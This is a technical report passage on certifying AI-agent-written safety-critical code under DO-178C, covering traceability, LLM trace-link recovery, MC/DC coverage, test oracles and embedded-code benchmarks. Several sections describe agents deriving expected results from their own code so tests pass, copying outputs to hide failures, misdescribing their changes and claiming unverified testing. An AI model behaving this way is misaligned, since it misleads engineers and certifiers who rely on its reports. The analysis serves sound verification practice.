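A prompt can serve as a low-level requirement if it meets the same criteria as any other. Zietsman lists accuracy, consistency, verifiability, traceability, suitable detail, and freedom from ambiguity and unintended functionality. The prompt "Add a cabin altitude warning and handle sensor failures sensibly" fails several of these because no tester can say what "sensibly" requires. LLR-27 would pass most of them, though a good reviewer would ask about the failed sensor. A prompt that contains LLR-27 word for word only repeats an existing requirement.

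Some teams may want to skip low-level requirements and have the agent write code directly from the high-level ones. DO-178C allows this, but the high-level requirements then also count as low-level requirements and must satisfy the objectives for both. They would need enough detail for the agent to write the code without making design decisions, so the team would still have to work out most of what a separate low-level requirements document would contain.

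Ordinary practice with agents falls well short of this. Abdo and Brom cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues, based on 21 interviews and 266 repositories, which found that specifications for agents mix intent with implementation detail. DO-178C separates the two so that reviewers can check the design against the intent. Zietsman reports that in a companion study, 37% of the documents that instruct or govern AI systems fell below a quality threshold, though the threshold comes from Zietsman's own framework. In the *EPIC Framework* interviews, some teams were moving towards older ways of managing requirements. One participant numbered requirements to check that the specification addressed each one, and another's team kept retired requirements visible so that a changed one "does not silently disappear". A third, however, thought agents could handle consistency by themselves.

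### Should a team record reasons as well as links?

A link shows that two items are related, but not that anyone had good grounds for accepting the code. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) separates three questions that a record might be used to answer: where something came from (provenance), how things relate (traceability), and whether the evidence available at the time was enough to allow the next step (justifiability). Only the justifiability question can lead to a refusal of that step.

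Azarang studied the release of AI systems, not links between requirements and code, but most of the proposed conditions also suit an agent's code changes. The team must release the version it evaluated, the test results must come from that version, and the approval must cover that version and come after the evidence. Suppose an engineer approves the cabin warning function, and the agent then tidies it and leaves the comment about LLR-27 in place. The link still looks right, but the approval and the test results belong to the old code. A script can catch this by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents.

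A further condition is that the model, instructions and tools stay the same from evaluation to use. This matters much less here, because changing the agent doesn't change how finished conventional code behaves. It does matter if a company later wants to know which agent configuration produced a faulty function. Azarang's survey of the documentation for 47 software delivery platforms found none that by default records an identifier calculated from the full configuration, so a company would have to build that record itself.

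Another kind of justification explains a design choice, such as why the default is 8,000 feet. Aviation has long required some of these explanations. Johnson's slides, *Software Development*, show that DO-178B required teams to record the rationale for design decisions that trace to safety-related system requirements. An agent can write such a rationale for every line with almost no effort.

The main objection is that an agent's stated reason may not be its real one. An agent might say it set a variable to 8,000 feet because that is the highest normal cabin altitude, when it had only followed a common habit of giving variables a default. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that agents' descriptions of their code changes do not always match the changes. A stated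 reason is harder to check than a description of a change, because there is no file to compare it with.

Because of this objection, the explanation can't be used as evidence of how the agent reached its decision. The objection is weaker against using the explanation to justify the decision, since an engineer can judge whether 8,000 feet is a safe assumption without knowing why the agent chose it. In this example, the stated reason is true but the choice is still wrong. A useful record would therefore give the claim, how it was checked and who accepted it. Azarang points out that auditors similarly treat answers to their questions as weak evidence and combine them with inspection or with repeating the work.

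### How well do language models recover missing links?

Researchers have mostly tested models on existing projects, where people had already identified the correct links. Precision is the share of a model's proposed links that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct links that it finds. In certification, reviewers have to spend time on incorrect links when precision is low, and they may never find the gaps left by low recall.

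| Study and method | Dataset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues, November 2026: requirements to code, one agent | eTour (tourism) | 23.6% | 87.3% |
| | iTrust (health care) | 11.6% | 85.7% |
| | Dronology (drones) | 18.3% | 69.7% |
| Banerjee and colleagues: requirements to code, debating agents | eTour | 32.2% | 83.4% |
| | iTrust | 15.0% | 79.4% |
| | Dronology | 26.3% | 50.4% |
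| Huang and colleagues, October 2026: high-level to low-level requirements | Industrial documents | 33.8% | 28.7% |
| | CM1-NASA | 46.4% | 71.1% |
| | Dronology | 41.2% | 63.6% |
| | MODIS | 50.0% | 26.8% |

Earlier methods first selected the 20 files whose wording was most similar to the requirement, then asked a model about each one. This limits recall, because the model never sees the other files. On Dronology, the first step lost more than half of the correct links. Banerjee and colleagues instead gave GPT-5 the whole codebase and told it to prefer false links to missed ones. In a second setup, one agent argued for links, another argued against them and a third decided. This gave reviewers fewer false links to reject but missed more of the correct ones.

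On Dronology, the single agent proposed 1,499 links, of which 274 were correct, and missed another 119 correct links. An engineer could reject the false links by checking only those proposed, about 14% of all possible pairs, but would have to search the remaining 8,989 pairs to find the missing ones.

In *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings*, Huang, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) ran the smaller Gemma 4 model on their own hardware because they could not send their confidential Japanese documents to an outside service. Many of the links involved diagrams or other images. The model found 49 of 171 links in the test documents. Keeping only the links it rated at full confidence had removed about two-thirds of the false links, but also about a quarter of the correct ones. Avionics companies often have similar limits on sharing documents, so these results may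 be closer to what they would get than results on public data.

Models do better on easier tasks, such as linking project issues to online discussions. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (August 2026) reports that up to 91% of the models' top five suggestions on this task were correct, but this figure does not account for links the models missed. In June, Hey and Frattini tested five methods for recovering trace links on 189 use cases. They found that implementation details in a requirement make links easier to recover, although textbooks usually treat such details as a defect. A requirement that uses the same words as the code is easier to match to it, whether or not the code is correct.

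None of these methods is good enough to build a certification record without a thorough human check. But GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may well do better. The studies measured how well models reconstruct links in code that others wrote. They did not measure how often links are right when an agent records them while writing the code, which is an easier task.

### What a script can check

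The usual way to avoid relying on a model for the final record is to have the agent draft the items and ordinary scripts compute the matrix, the table that shows every link. *DO-178C Traceability*, an article promoting a tool called the V-Model Extension Pack, describes a process in which a language model drafts and numbers requirements, designs and test procedures. Scripts search the files for these numbers, build the matrix, calculate what share of the requirements have tests and flag tests that belong to no requirement. Engineers review the drafts, and a version control system records every change. The same files always produce the same matrix, and anyone can read the scripts.

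Ribeiro and colleagues built a similar system with aerospace engineers. Their tool monitors each proposed code change, updates the links and records who changed what and when. The timestamps are useful for agent-written code because they show whether a requirement existed before the code linked to it. *ReqToCode* (2026) proposes building traceability into the structure of the codebase.

Scripts like these can reliably find a requirement with no test, a function with no requirement or a link to a deleted item, but they can't check whether a link is true. In the article's example, a model writes 250 milliseconds where the limit should be 150. If the design, code and tests all repeat the error, the matrix is complete even though the software is too slow. The cabin warning would also pass, because the script finds "LLR-27" in the comment and can't detect that the function does more than that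 requirement specifies.

For each trace link, a reviewer has to read both the requirement and the code, and check that the code implements the whole requirement and does nothing the requirement doesn't account for. Tests help a good deal with the first check. The second takes more effort because the reviewer must explain every constant, branch and default in the function, and an agent can produce these much faster than a person can explain them.

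## What does structural coverage prove when an agent writes both code and tests?

Structural coverage shows which parts of a program the tests exercised, but not whether the program did the right thing. Checking that depends on the test oracle, the source of each test's expected result. If an agent writes the code and then takes the expected results from that code, the tests can pass and meet every coverage target in the standards even though the program is wrong. Coverage still helps find code that no requirement explains, provided the team derived its tests from the requirements.

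### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute at least once. Decision coverage requires each decision, meaning a complete true-or-false expression, to come out true in some test and false in another. Branch coverage is similar but counts only the decisions that change which code runs next. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) adds requirements for a decision's conditions, which are its individual true-or-false inputs. Each condition must take both values, and the tests must show that it can change the decision's outcome on its own.

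Suppose an agent writes the code that unlocks an airliner's thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing:

```c
if (lever_pulled && (left_on_ground || right_on_ground)) {
    unlock_reversers();
}
```

The decision is A and (B or C), where A means that the pilot has pulled the lever, and B and C mean that sensors on the left and right landing gear detect the aircraft's weight. TTF is a test in which A and B are true and C is false. That one test executes every statement. Adding FTF, which makes the decision false, completes decision coverage. MC/DC needs two more tests, TFF and TFT. TTF and FTF differ only in A and give different results, so A independently affects the decision. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFT and TFF for C.

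Testing every combination of n conditions takes 2ⁿ tests, but the strictest form of MC/DC can need as few as n + 1. For a decision with 20 conditions, that is 21 tests instead of more than a million. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) describes a looser form, masking MC/DC, which lets other conditions change between two tests if they cannot affect the outcome. It can need as few as 2√n tests, rounded up, which is nine for 20 conditions. Earlier work cited in the paper found the two forms about equally good at finding defects.

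| Measure | DO-178C | IEC 61508-3 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Levels A, B and C | Recommended at SIL 1, highly recommended at SILs 2 to 4 | Highly recommended at ASILs A and B, recommended at C and D |
| Decision or branch coverage | Levels A and B | Recommended at SILs 1 and 2, highly recommended at SILs 3 and 4 | Recommended at ASIL A, highly recommended at B to D |
| MC/DC | Level A | Recommended at SILs 1 to 3, highly recommended at SIL 4 | Recommended at ASILs A to C, highly recommended at D |

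Parasoft, which makes test tools, lists these grades for IEC 61508-3 in its *Guide to Achieving Functional Safety in Industrial Automation*. Qt Group, another test tool maker, publishes them for statement and branch coverage in ISO 26262. DO-178C requires no structural coverage at Level D.

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) treats coverage as one measure of how complete the testing is, not of software quality.

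### Why the tests must come from the requirements

DO-178C requires the team to derive its tests from the requirements, so code that the tests miss has three main explanations: a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not exist. The team has to find out which applies before it can close the gap properly.

Some gaps in structural coverage are legitimate. *Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software* (Weiss, Schulz and Wittner, 2026) gives the example of defensive code for a state that would be unsafe to provoke on the real system. The paper would accept such a gap if the team documents the reason and links it to the code.

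A coverage gap can expose unrequested code, such as the default of 8,000 feet for a failed sensor in the previous section's cabin altitude warning. The two tests, at 9,000 and 11,000 feet, execute every statement in the function, so statement coverage is complete and a Level C team would see nothing wrong. Decision coverage, which is required from Level B up, shows that neither test used an invalid sensor reading. An engineer who looks for the requirement behind that case finds none, and so discovers the default.

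The result is different if someone simply tells the agent to raise coverage to 100%. The agent can read the function, add a test with an invalid reading and record "warning off" as the expected result, because that is what the code does. The gap disappears from the coverage report, and the unsafe default now has a passing test.

### A wrong program with full coverage

Suppose the requirement for the thrust reversers was that both sensors must detect weight, so the decision should have been A and B and C. With the agent's code, a single faulty sensor could defeat the protection against unlocking the reversers in flight. The table compares the code's output with the required output for the inputs in two sets of tests.

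| Inputs (A, B, C) | Result from the code | Result the requirement calls for | Test derived from the code | Test derived from the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | Unlock | Unlock | | Yes |
| TTF | Unlock | Stay locked | Yes | Yes |
| TFT | Unlock | Stay locked | Yes | Yes |
| TFF | Stay locked | Stay locked | Yes | |
| FTT | Stay locked | Stay locked | | Yes |
| FTF | Stay locked | Stay locked | Yes | |

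If the agent derives both the inputs and the expected results from its code, the expected result for TTF and TFT is that the reversers unlock. All four tests then pass with 100% MC/DC, but they don't detect the fault.

Engineers can instead apply the logic of MC/DC to the requirement, an approach that NASA's software engineering handbook illustrates for requirements with several conditions. They start with all three conditions true (TTT) and make one false at a time, which gives FTT, TFT and TTF. The code fails TFT and TTF.

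Both sets include TTF and TFT, the inputs that expose the fault. The agent's tests ran these inputs but accepted the wrong outputs. Adding more inputs would not have helped, because all eight possible combinations would pass if the expected results came from the code. Coverage only measures how much of the program the tests reach, so the expected results have to come from somewhere other than the program.

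The tests derived from the requirement also leave a coverage gap in the faulty code. None of them sets both B and C to false, so they never show that either B or C alone can change the outcome. An engineer investigating the gap would see that the code treats the two sensors as alternatives. Coverage therefore gives the team a second way to find the fault, but only because the tests were not derived from the code.

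### Generating tests to satisfy coverage

Engineers could generate tests automatically long before language models. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (2015), Gay, Staats and colleagues examined how well such tests find faults. They studied four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking and two parts of an infusion pump. For each system they made 250 faulty versions, known as mutants, each with one small change such as a different operator, and removed those they could identify as harmless.

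A model checker, a tool that searches a program's possible states, then generated tests to satisfy each coverage measure. The researchers trimmed the tests to small sets that kept the same coverage and compared each set with random tests of equal total length. The table gives the median percentage of mutants that the tests detected. The tests checked only the system's outputs, except in the fourth column.

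| System | Tests generated for MC/DC | Random tests of equal length | Tests generated for MC/DC, also checking internal variables | Tests generated for Observable MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8 | 93.4 | 96.7 | 95.3 |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3 | 78.2 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6 | 36.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 96.3 | 95.7 |
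| Shuttle docking | 23.3 | 2.0 | 72.3 | 26.9 |
| Infusion pump manager | 31.6 | 11.3 | 69.6 | 43.3 |
| Infusion pump alarms | 40.5 | 14.6 | 78.9 | 58.3 |

Tests generated to achieve MC/DC found fewer faults than random tests on all four avionics systems. On the other three systems, where random inputs seldom reached the code, the MC/DC tests found many more faults than random tests but still missed more than half.

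Gay and colleagues also found that tests generated specifically for MC/DC caught 59.3% of the faults in the vertical flight guidance system, while a subset of random tests with the same MC/DC coverage caught 81.9%. They therefore recommend using coverage as a supplement to testing, not as the target for generating tests.

One reason for the weak results is that a condition can affect its own decision without affecting any output. Suppose the agent splits the reverser logic into two steps:

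```c
on_ground = left_on_ground || right_on_ground;
unlock = lever_pulled && on_ground;
```

Three tests, TTF, FFT and TFF, achieve MC/DC on both lines, whereas the single expression needed four. But the only test in which the right sensor is true also has the lever unpulled, so the reversers stay locked whatever the sensor reads. If someone deleted the right sensor from the first line, all three tests would still pass. The way an agent lays out its code can therefore change how much testing MC/DC requires. *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (2014) examines this dependence. Observable MC/DC prevents such untested effects by requiring each condition's effect to reach an output, and it did better than ordinary MC/DC on every system tested.

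The oracle made the biggest difference in some cases. With tests generated for the same coverage measure, checking internal variables as well as outputs raised detection on the first part of the cockpit display from 18.6% to 88.6%. All these figures depend on correct expected results, which the researchers had because they knew the correct version of each program, but a team testing new code from an agent has no such version.

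The pump software also came with ten real faults from an earlier version. One let a patient stop the pump during a dose, restart it and immediately request another dose. For these faults, the tool generated its tests from the faulty version, as it would in practice. In the worst case, those tests performed 93.4% worse than random tests of the same size.

### When language models write the tests

Early language models struggled to achieve MC/DC. The survey *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026) reports a trial by Korraprolu and colleagues in which six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, wrote tests from 25 requirements. Average decision coverage was 78.9%, but average MC/DC was 43.9%. This obstacle is probably temporary, because the models are old and a current agent can run a coverage tool, see which conditions it has missed and add tests until none are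 left.

Whether those tests would find faults is a separate question, which researchers often study with mutation testing. They plant small faults in the code, as Gay and colleagues did, and calculate a mutation score, the percentage of faults that make at least one test fail. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that some test suites reached 100% coverage but had a mutation score of 4%. A suite could score this low if it ran every line but checked almost nothing about the results.

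The problem is not unique to language models. Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, studied the existing tests of eleven open-source Java projects. They reversed each decision outcome that the tests had exercised, and for 18% of these outcomes no test failed. In a sample of 22 of these undetected changes, about a third were harmless because they left the program's results unchanged. But independently planted faults were 12 to 55 percentage points more likely to go undetected in code that depended on the unchecked outcomes.

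Language models also tend to test normal cases and neglect unusual ones. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, collected 14,320 tests that four models, including GPT-5.4, wrote for 895 complex Java functions. The tests tried both values of true-or-false inputs in more than 93% of cases on average, but missing (null) inputs in only 34.8% and negative numbers in 23.8%. They were weakest on error-handling code, where they scored 0.10 out of 1. Safety-critical software has to handle such unusual cases, for example when a sensor fails or gives an impossible reading.

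About a fifth of the tests did not compile or run successfully, and 15.6% of the test failures came from wrong expected results. A failing test is visible, but if an agent fixes it by copying the program's actual output into the test, the failure disappears whether the error was in the test or the program.

#### Tests written from faulty code

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) came closest to testing the thrust reverser scenario. Eleven models wrote tests for 318 Java methods with real, known bugs, once from the corrected code and once from the buggy code, producing 101,123 tests.

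When the models wrote tests from the corrected code, those whose tests covered more branches also detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. Among test suites from a single model, however, the correlation was typically below 0.2. When the models wrote tests from the buggy code, the correlation was weak in every comparison. Certification of new software resembles the buggy case because nobody yet knows whether the code is right. It also resembles the single-model case because the assessor is usually judging one agent's tests rather than comparing several models.

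One method in the study, taken from real software, was supposed to report whether two pieces of text were the same. The buggy version returned false when they had the same characters but were stored as different types. A model wrote a test expecting true when it was given the correct code, but a test expecting false when it was given the buggy code. As in the reverser example, the second test had the right input but the wrong expected result.

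In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote both the code and the tests. The study counts a fault as triggered if a test input makes the faulty program's output differ from a correct program's, and as detected if the test's expected result also shows that the output is wrong. Across 6,066 faults in Python programs, test suites chosen for full statement coverage triggered 32.9%, and those chosen for branch coverage triggered 38.9%. The suites detected only about 1 to 2% of the faults, because tests often passed despite the wrong output.

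These detection rates are lower than a team should expect on ordinary faults. The researchers discarded 43,272 of 73,785 faulty programs as easy to catch, then kept only the hardest fault for each task and model. Some task descriptions were deliberately vague or incomplete, and most of the models were small. The gap between the triggering and detection rates is more informative than either rate, because both come from the same hard faults.

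Hamidi and colleagues then hid the code and had the models write new expected results from the task description. For suites chosen by mutation testing, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. The largest increase was for GPT-5 mini on one set of tasks, from 1% to 28.6%. Detection did not change for suites chosen by statement or branch coverage, which is puzzling because they also received new expected results. The experiment supports separating the oracle from the code, but it also shows that a model can misread a description even when it can't see the code.

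### Why a cheap target is a weak signal

Full coverage used to take considerable effort, much of it useful. To test a branch that handles a failed sensor, an engineer had to work out what would trigger it and what the code should do then. This often meant going back to the requirement, where the engineer might notice a gap. High coverage was therefore some evidence that people had thought about the code.

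An agent can reach the same coverage figure without that thought. *EmbC-Test* (Harnot, Komarnicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes 270 tests an hour for embedded C software, and estimates that it could save up to 66% of testing time. In an industrial trial, 85% of the tests passed. This automation is useful, but a pass shows only that the program and the test agree.

Prompts for writing tests often make coverage the goal. The standard prompt in *STMutants* (2026), a set of planted faults for industrial control programs, includes the program's code and the instruction to "maximize both statement and branch coverages". A model can follow this instruction without checking whether the code does what it should.

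Selecting tests by coverage can also remove tests that detect faults. In an example from *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026), two tests each execute every statement, and a third detects the fault without adding any coverage. A tool that keeps only tests that raise coverage would discard the third. The paper proposes instead measuring which stated requirements the tests cover, using a language model to match tests to requirements. In the example, this measure flags the requirement that only the third test checks.

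If every team can reach 100% structural coverage in an afternoon, reaching it no longer distinguishes careful testing from careless testing. Coverage from the first test run is more informative, as long as the team wrote the tests from the requirements without looking at the code. An assessor could ask for that first figure and an explanation of each gap, written before anyone added more tests. Weiss and colleagues similarly want teams to stop writing formal unit tests just to "manufacture" coverage numbers.

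### Can agents make better tests cheap too?

The best reply to this criticism is that agents reduce the cost of every kind of testing, including kinds that find more faults. A team that could once afford only enough testing to satisfy the coverage objective can now have an agent write many tests for each requirement, including tests of invalid inputs and boundary values.

The agent can also write property-based tests, which check a general rule on many generated inputs instead of listing cases. For the thrust reversers, the rule might be "If either sensor does not detect weight, the reversers stay locked." A tool that tries all eight input combinations would find the fault at TTF and TFT. A safety engineer can check this one rule against the requirement much faster than they could check several hundred tests.

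Mutation testing used to be impractical for many projects because someone had to study each planted fault that the tests missed. The 2025 work on mutation-guided generation automates this by returning the undetected faults to the model, which writes more tests to catch them. On 204 programs, this approach got much higher mutation scores than simple prompts or EvoSuite, a conventional test generator. It would quickly improve a suite that had full coverage and a 4% mutation score.

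A high mutation score does not show that the test oracle is correct. Suppose a mutation tool changes "or" to "and" in the reverser code and happens to correct it. The agent's test for TTF expects the reversers to unlock, so it fails on the corrected program, and the tool counts the correction as a planted fault that the tests caught. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores for buggy code because mutation testing starts from tests that pass, which excludes any test that has exposed the existing bug.

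Existing behaviour is a good oracle once a team has verified it. If an agent reorganises a function that engineers have already checked, tests taken from the old version can show whether the behaviour has changed. Results from Zhao and colleagues on corrected code suggest that coverage and mutation scores are useful here. These scores are less informative for a new function, which has no trusted version to compare with.

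Making tests easier to produce therefore helps most when the expected results come from the requirements and an engineer reviews them. The review can be short; for the reversers, the engineer checks four expected results against one requirement. A separate agent could write the expected results without seeing the code, but it might misread the requirement in the same way as the first agent. The section on independent verification covers this risk. The team should also prevent the agent that writes the code from editing the approved tests.

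### What coverage still catches

Coverage remains one of the few automatic ways to find code that nobody asked for. If an agent adds a maintenance mode or leaves in a debugging shortcut, tests derived from the requirements will probably never run it, and the coverage report will list the unexecuted lines. The report takes little effort to produce and does not depend on what the agent says about its work.

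The team has to measure the right program, though. Weiss and two colleagues point out that full coverage of one build doesn't show that the tests exercised code the build settings left out, which may still ship in another version. Measurement can also change the program. In one of their trials, a common coverage tool inserted extra instructions that made the code 62.5% larger and increased its running time by 147%. They recommend measuring coverage during integration tests on the real device, using the processor's own tracing hardware. Two of the three work for a company that sells tools for this. But the approach also has an advantage when agents write the tests, because integration tests usually start from requirements and are harder to write merely to execute a particular line.

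Coverage cannot reveal code that is missing. Suppose the agent had forgotten the right sensor and written only `A and B`. The four tests derived from the requirement would still achieve full MC/DC, and the coverage report would show no gap. The team would find the omission only because the program unlocks the reversers in test TTF, when they should stay locked.

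## How good is AI-written safety-critical code in practice?

The best agents of 2026 write correct code for most small, clearly specified control tasks, but language models still do badly on tasks where several machines have to work together. Most of the evidence comes from simulators, laboratory boards and coding-rule checkers, and very little of it compares AI-written code with code by engineers. Nobody yet knows whether AI-written code contains more faults than human code after both have gone through the checks the standards require.

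### How many embedded teams use AI?

The claim that about 80% of embedded software teams use AI tools comes from a survey RunSafe Security (2025) published that December. The company questioned more than 200 professionals in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany who work on embedded systems (computers built into other products) in critical infrastructure. Of these, 80.5% said they currently used AI tools in embedded development, and 83.5% said they had deployed AI-generated code to production systems.

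Both figures use broad definitions, so they show less than they seem to. According to Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development*, "use" included help with testing or documentation as well as code generation. Testing was the most common use, at 28%, followed by code generation at 19%. The production figure includes respondents who had deployed AI-generated code only in limited cases. Oddly, more respondents had deployed such code than currently used AI tools, which suggests that some of them read the questions loosely.

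RunSafe sells protection for embedded software, so it benefits if customers believe AI-generated code is widespread and risky. The survey is reasonable evidence that AI tools are common among people who build embedded systems. But the headline figures don't distinguish safety-critical code, such as a pump's dose check, from other code, such as its data logger, so they don't measure how much safety-critical code AI has written.

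### Tests from 2025

The models researchers tested in 2025 are now out of date, but the results show which failures to look for in newer ones.

MISRA, an automotive software group, publishes rules for C and C++ that ban error-prone constructs, such as automatic conversions between signed and unsigned numbers. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots to write checksum functions, which detect corrupted data, and told them to comply fully with MISRA C++. Each program had only 52 to 69 lines, but a checking tool found violations in all five: 13 in DeepSeek's, 18 in ChatGPT's, 25 in Copilot's, 32 in Gemini's and 67 in Meta AI's.

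These counts make the code look worse than it was. Sixteen of ChatGPT's 18 violations were on two lines that only tested the checksums, and one of the other two violations was of an advisory rule. ChatGPT fixed the last one when Umer pointed it out. The trial used one prompt and one simple task, and no engineer wrote the same functions for comparison.

In *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) tested how AI-written code behaved in a traffic simulator. The researchers, from Volvo Cars and two universities in Gothenburg, asked six models to write four driving functions in Python, with 20 attempts at each. A program succeeded only if it passed every test.

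| Driving function | GPT-4, successes in 20 attempts | Best of the five open models |
|---|---|---|
| Brake above a set speed | 20 | 17 |
| Change lane to the right when another vehicle is in the same lane | 18 | 2 |
| Adapt speed to the vehicle in front | 6 | 3 |
| Change lane to avoid an imminent collision | 1 | 0 |

The researchers also catalogued the failures to help human reviewers. Several are easy to miss in a quick reading of the code:

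- Some programs achieved the goal by a forbidden route, such as putting the car into reverse when the requirement was to brake.
- Some asked for one lane change in two steps, so the car moved two lanes and left the road.
- Most models divided by the difference in speed between two vehicles without allowing for a difference of zero.
- One model often assumed that the first car in a list was the car in front.
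- Some programs used unsafe thresholds, so the car changed lane too late.

The problems with the thresholds arise partly because the researchers deliberately left the values out of the requirements. An engineer would look them up in a regulation or ask a colleague. A model that guesses them makes the kind of undeclared design decision that DO-178C treats as a derived requirement.

In *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025), including many of the same researchers, built a loop that returned simulation results to GPT-4. The model wrote the collision-avoidance function from scratch 20 times and corrected each program once. Of the 40 resulting versions, version 26 passed all seven tests. Only five of the 20 corrections improved the program, while six left it unable to run in at least some scenarios. Eleven experts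 from two carmakers watched a demonstration, and all rated the tool useful or very useful, most often because they expected it to reduce developers' workload. They still wanted people to review and test any production code.

Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, used a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write adaptive cruise control in C++. The model took 16.3 attempts on average to pass all the pre-simulation checks. About half of those attempts were needed to pass unit tests, and 4.3 to pass a static checker that covered some MISRA rules. In the simulator, all three programs stayed about 10 metres behind the car in front and kept within the braking limit. This shows that automatic checks can compensate for a weak model on a well-known function, but three programs in one simulated setting are too few to estimate a failure rate.

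### What general coding benchmarks leave out

In a general coding benchmark such as SWE-bench, an agent fixes bugs in open-source software and can run the program and its tests on the same computer. Firmware, the software that runs directly on a device's chip, is harder to test this way. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that firmware may compile and load correctly but still fail because it misreads a sensor or drives a pin with the wrong polarity. An agent working in a text terminal cannot see either fault.

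Several studies from late 2026 try to close this gap. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested agents on 598 firmware tasks using simulated boards. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco et al., 2026) used five control tasks with simulated tanks, heaters and pressure vessels. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) had models write programs for simulated factory equipment, and *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara et al., 2026) gave agents real radio hardware.

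| Often missing from general benchmarks | Example of a failure | Treatment in the newer studies |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A valve closes 50 milliseconds too late | Zhao and colleagues check the hardware's state at set times |
| Memory limits | The program runs out of memory after several hours | Zhao and colleagues use small chips that the program must fit on |
| Concurrency | Two jobs claim the same robot arm | Kim and colleagues include jobs that share equipment |
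| Hardware interfaces | One wrong bit leaves a sensor in the wrong mode | Zhao and colleagues simulate 41 components; Shah and colleagues use real devices |
| Fault handling | The controller keeps using the last reading from a dead sensor | García-Carrasco and colleagues test missing and malformed inputs |
| Incomplete requirements | Nobody specified what to do when the sensor fails | Researchers try to remove such gaps |

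Timing also matters because a controller reads inputs and sets outputs in short, repeated cycles, and a correct output can come a cycle too late. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) therefore presents 301 controller tasks for cycle-by-cycle evaluation. García-Carrasco's team notes that its own tasks do not cover communication software, power management or firmware that relies heavily on interrupts (signals that make a processor pause its current work to handle something urgent).

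The last row of the table is probably the most important. A benchmark needs clear requirements, because otherwise it would penalise a model for a reasonable interpretation. García-Carrasco's team graded only behaviour that the task description stated. An automated process repaired EmbedGym's ambiguous prompts, and Kim's team revised 18 of its 100 task descriptions after practitioners reviewed them. But Rushby traced essentially all known flight software failures to bad requirements. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about the type of fault that has mattered most in aviation.

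### Firmware agents in 2026

EmbedGym lets an agent change a simulated sensor's reading, press a button and inspect what each component does. Eight models attempted every task under three conditions, for a total of 14,352 runs. Hidden tests checked the final programs.

With only a compiler for feedback, the agents produced code that compiled in 99.7% of runs, but 19.9% of the compiled programs failed the hidden tests. The failure rate ranged from 6.7% for the best model to 39% for the weakest. Letting the agents run their programs and read the printed messages raised the overall pass rate only from 79.9% to 80.8%. When they could also change the inputs and inspect the components, the pass rate rose to 89.1% overall and 98.2% for the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

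One task shows why printed messages are not enough to check that code works. A sensor had to switch every second between measuring ultraviolet and ordinary light, but the agent set the wrong bit, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode. The program kept reporting zero ultraviolet, which looked right because a sensor indoors would normally read zero. The agent found the bug only when it set the simulated ultraviolet level to 1,500 and still saw zero.

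The researchers checked the simulator by loading 60 of the programs onto real boards, and 59 behaved as they had in simulation. The pass rates are therefore credible for tasks of this kind. Each run was limited to 100 steps and one dollar, though a company could spend far more on a safety function.

The remaining failures are more worrying than the pass rate. In 96.8% of them, the agent had tested its program with changing inputs. In 43.1%, the agent overlooked an error visible in its own test output. In another 34.9%, it tried only normal inputs and never the case that failed. An agent's claim to have tested its code is therefore weak evidence that the code works, even when the claim is true. Shah's team found that small models often make claims they have not verified. In that study, access to real radio equipment raised task completion from 54% to 79%, and from 17% to 83% on the hardest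 task, but the researchers still considered independent hardware checks necessary.

García-Carrasco's tasks are closer to safety functions. In one, a controller regulates the pressure in a vessel with a door. It must keep the vent open until it has valid readings from both the pressure and door sensors, respond at once if the door opens, and never run the compressor with the vent open. Agents wrote their own tests and had one chance to submit. GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs across the five tasks. It failed once on the hardest task, a timed sequence of filtering, settling and draining. Smaller models passed between zero and nine runs.

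With so few runs, GPT-5.4's true success rate on these tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 99%. It also passed 13 of 15 without testing tools, so the tasks may be too easy to show how much testing helps a strong model.

### Programs that coordinate machines

Results are much worse for programs that coordinate factory equipment. A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives devices such as motors, conveyors and grippers. Kim's team tested six models on 100 PLC tasks, running each program under several conditions, such as slower equipment. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of both easy cases, which involve a single function, and medium cases, which link several functions in one job. It succeeded in only 24.5% of hard cases, where independent jobs share equipment.

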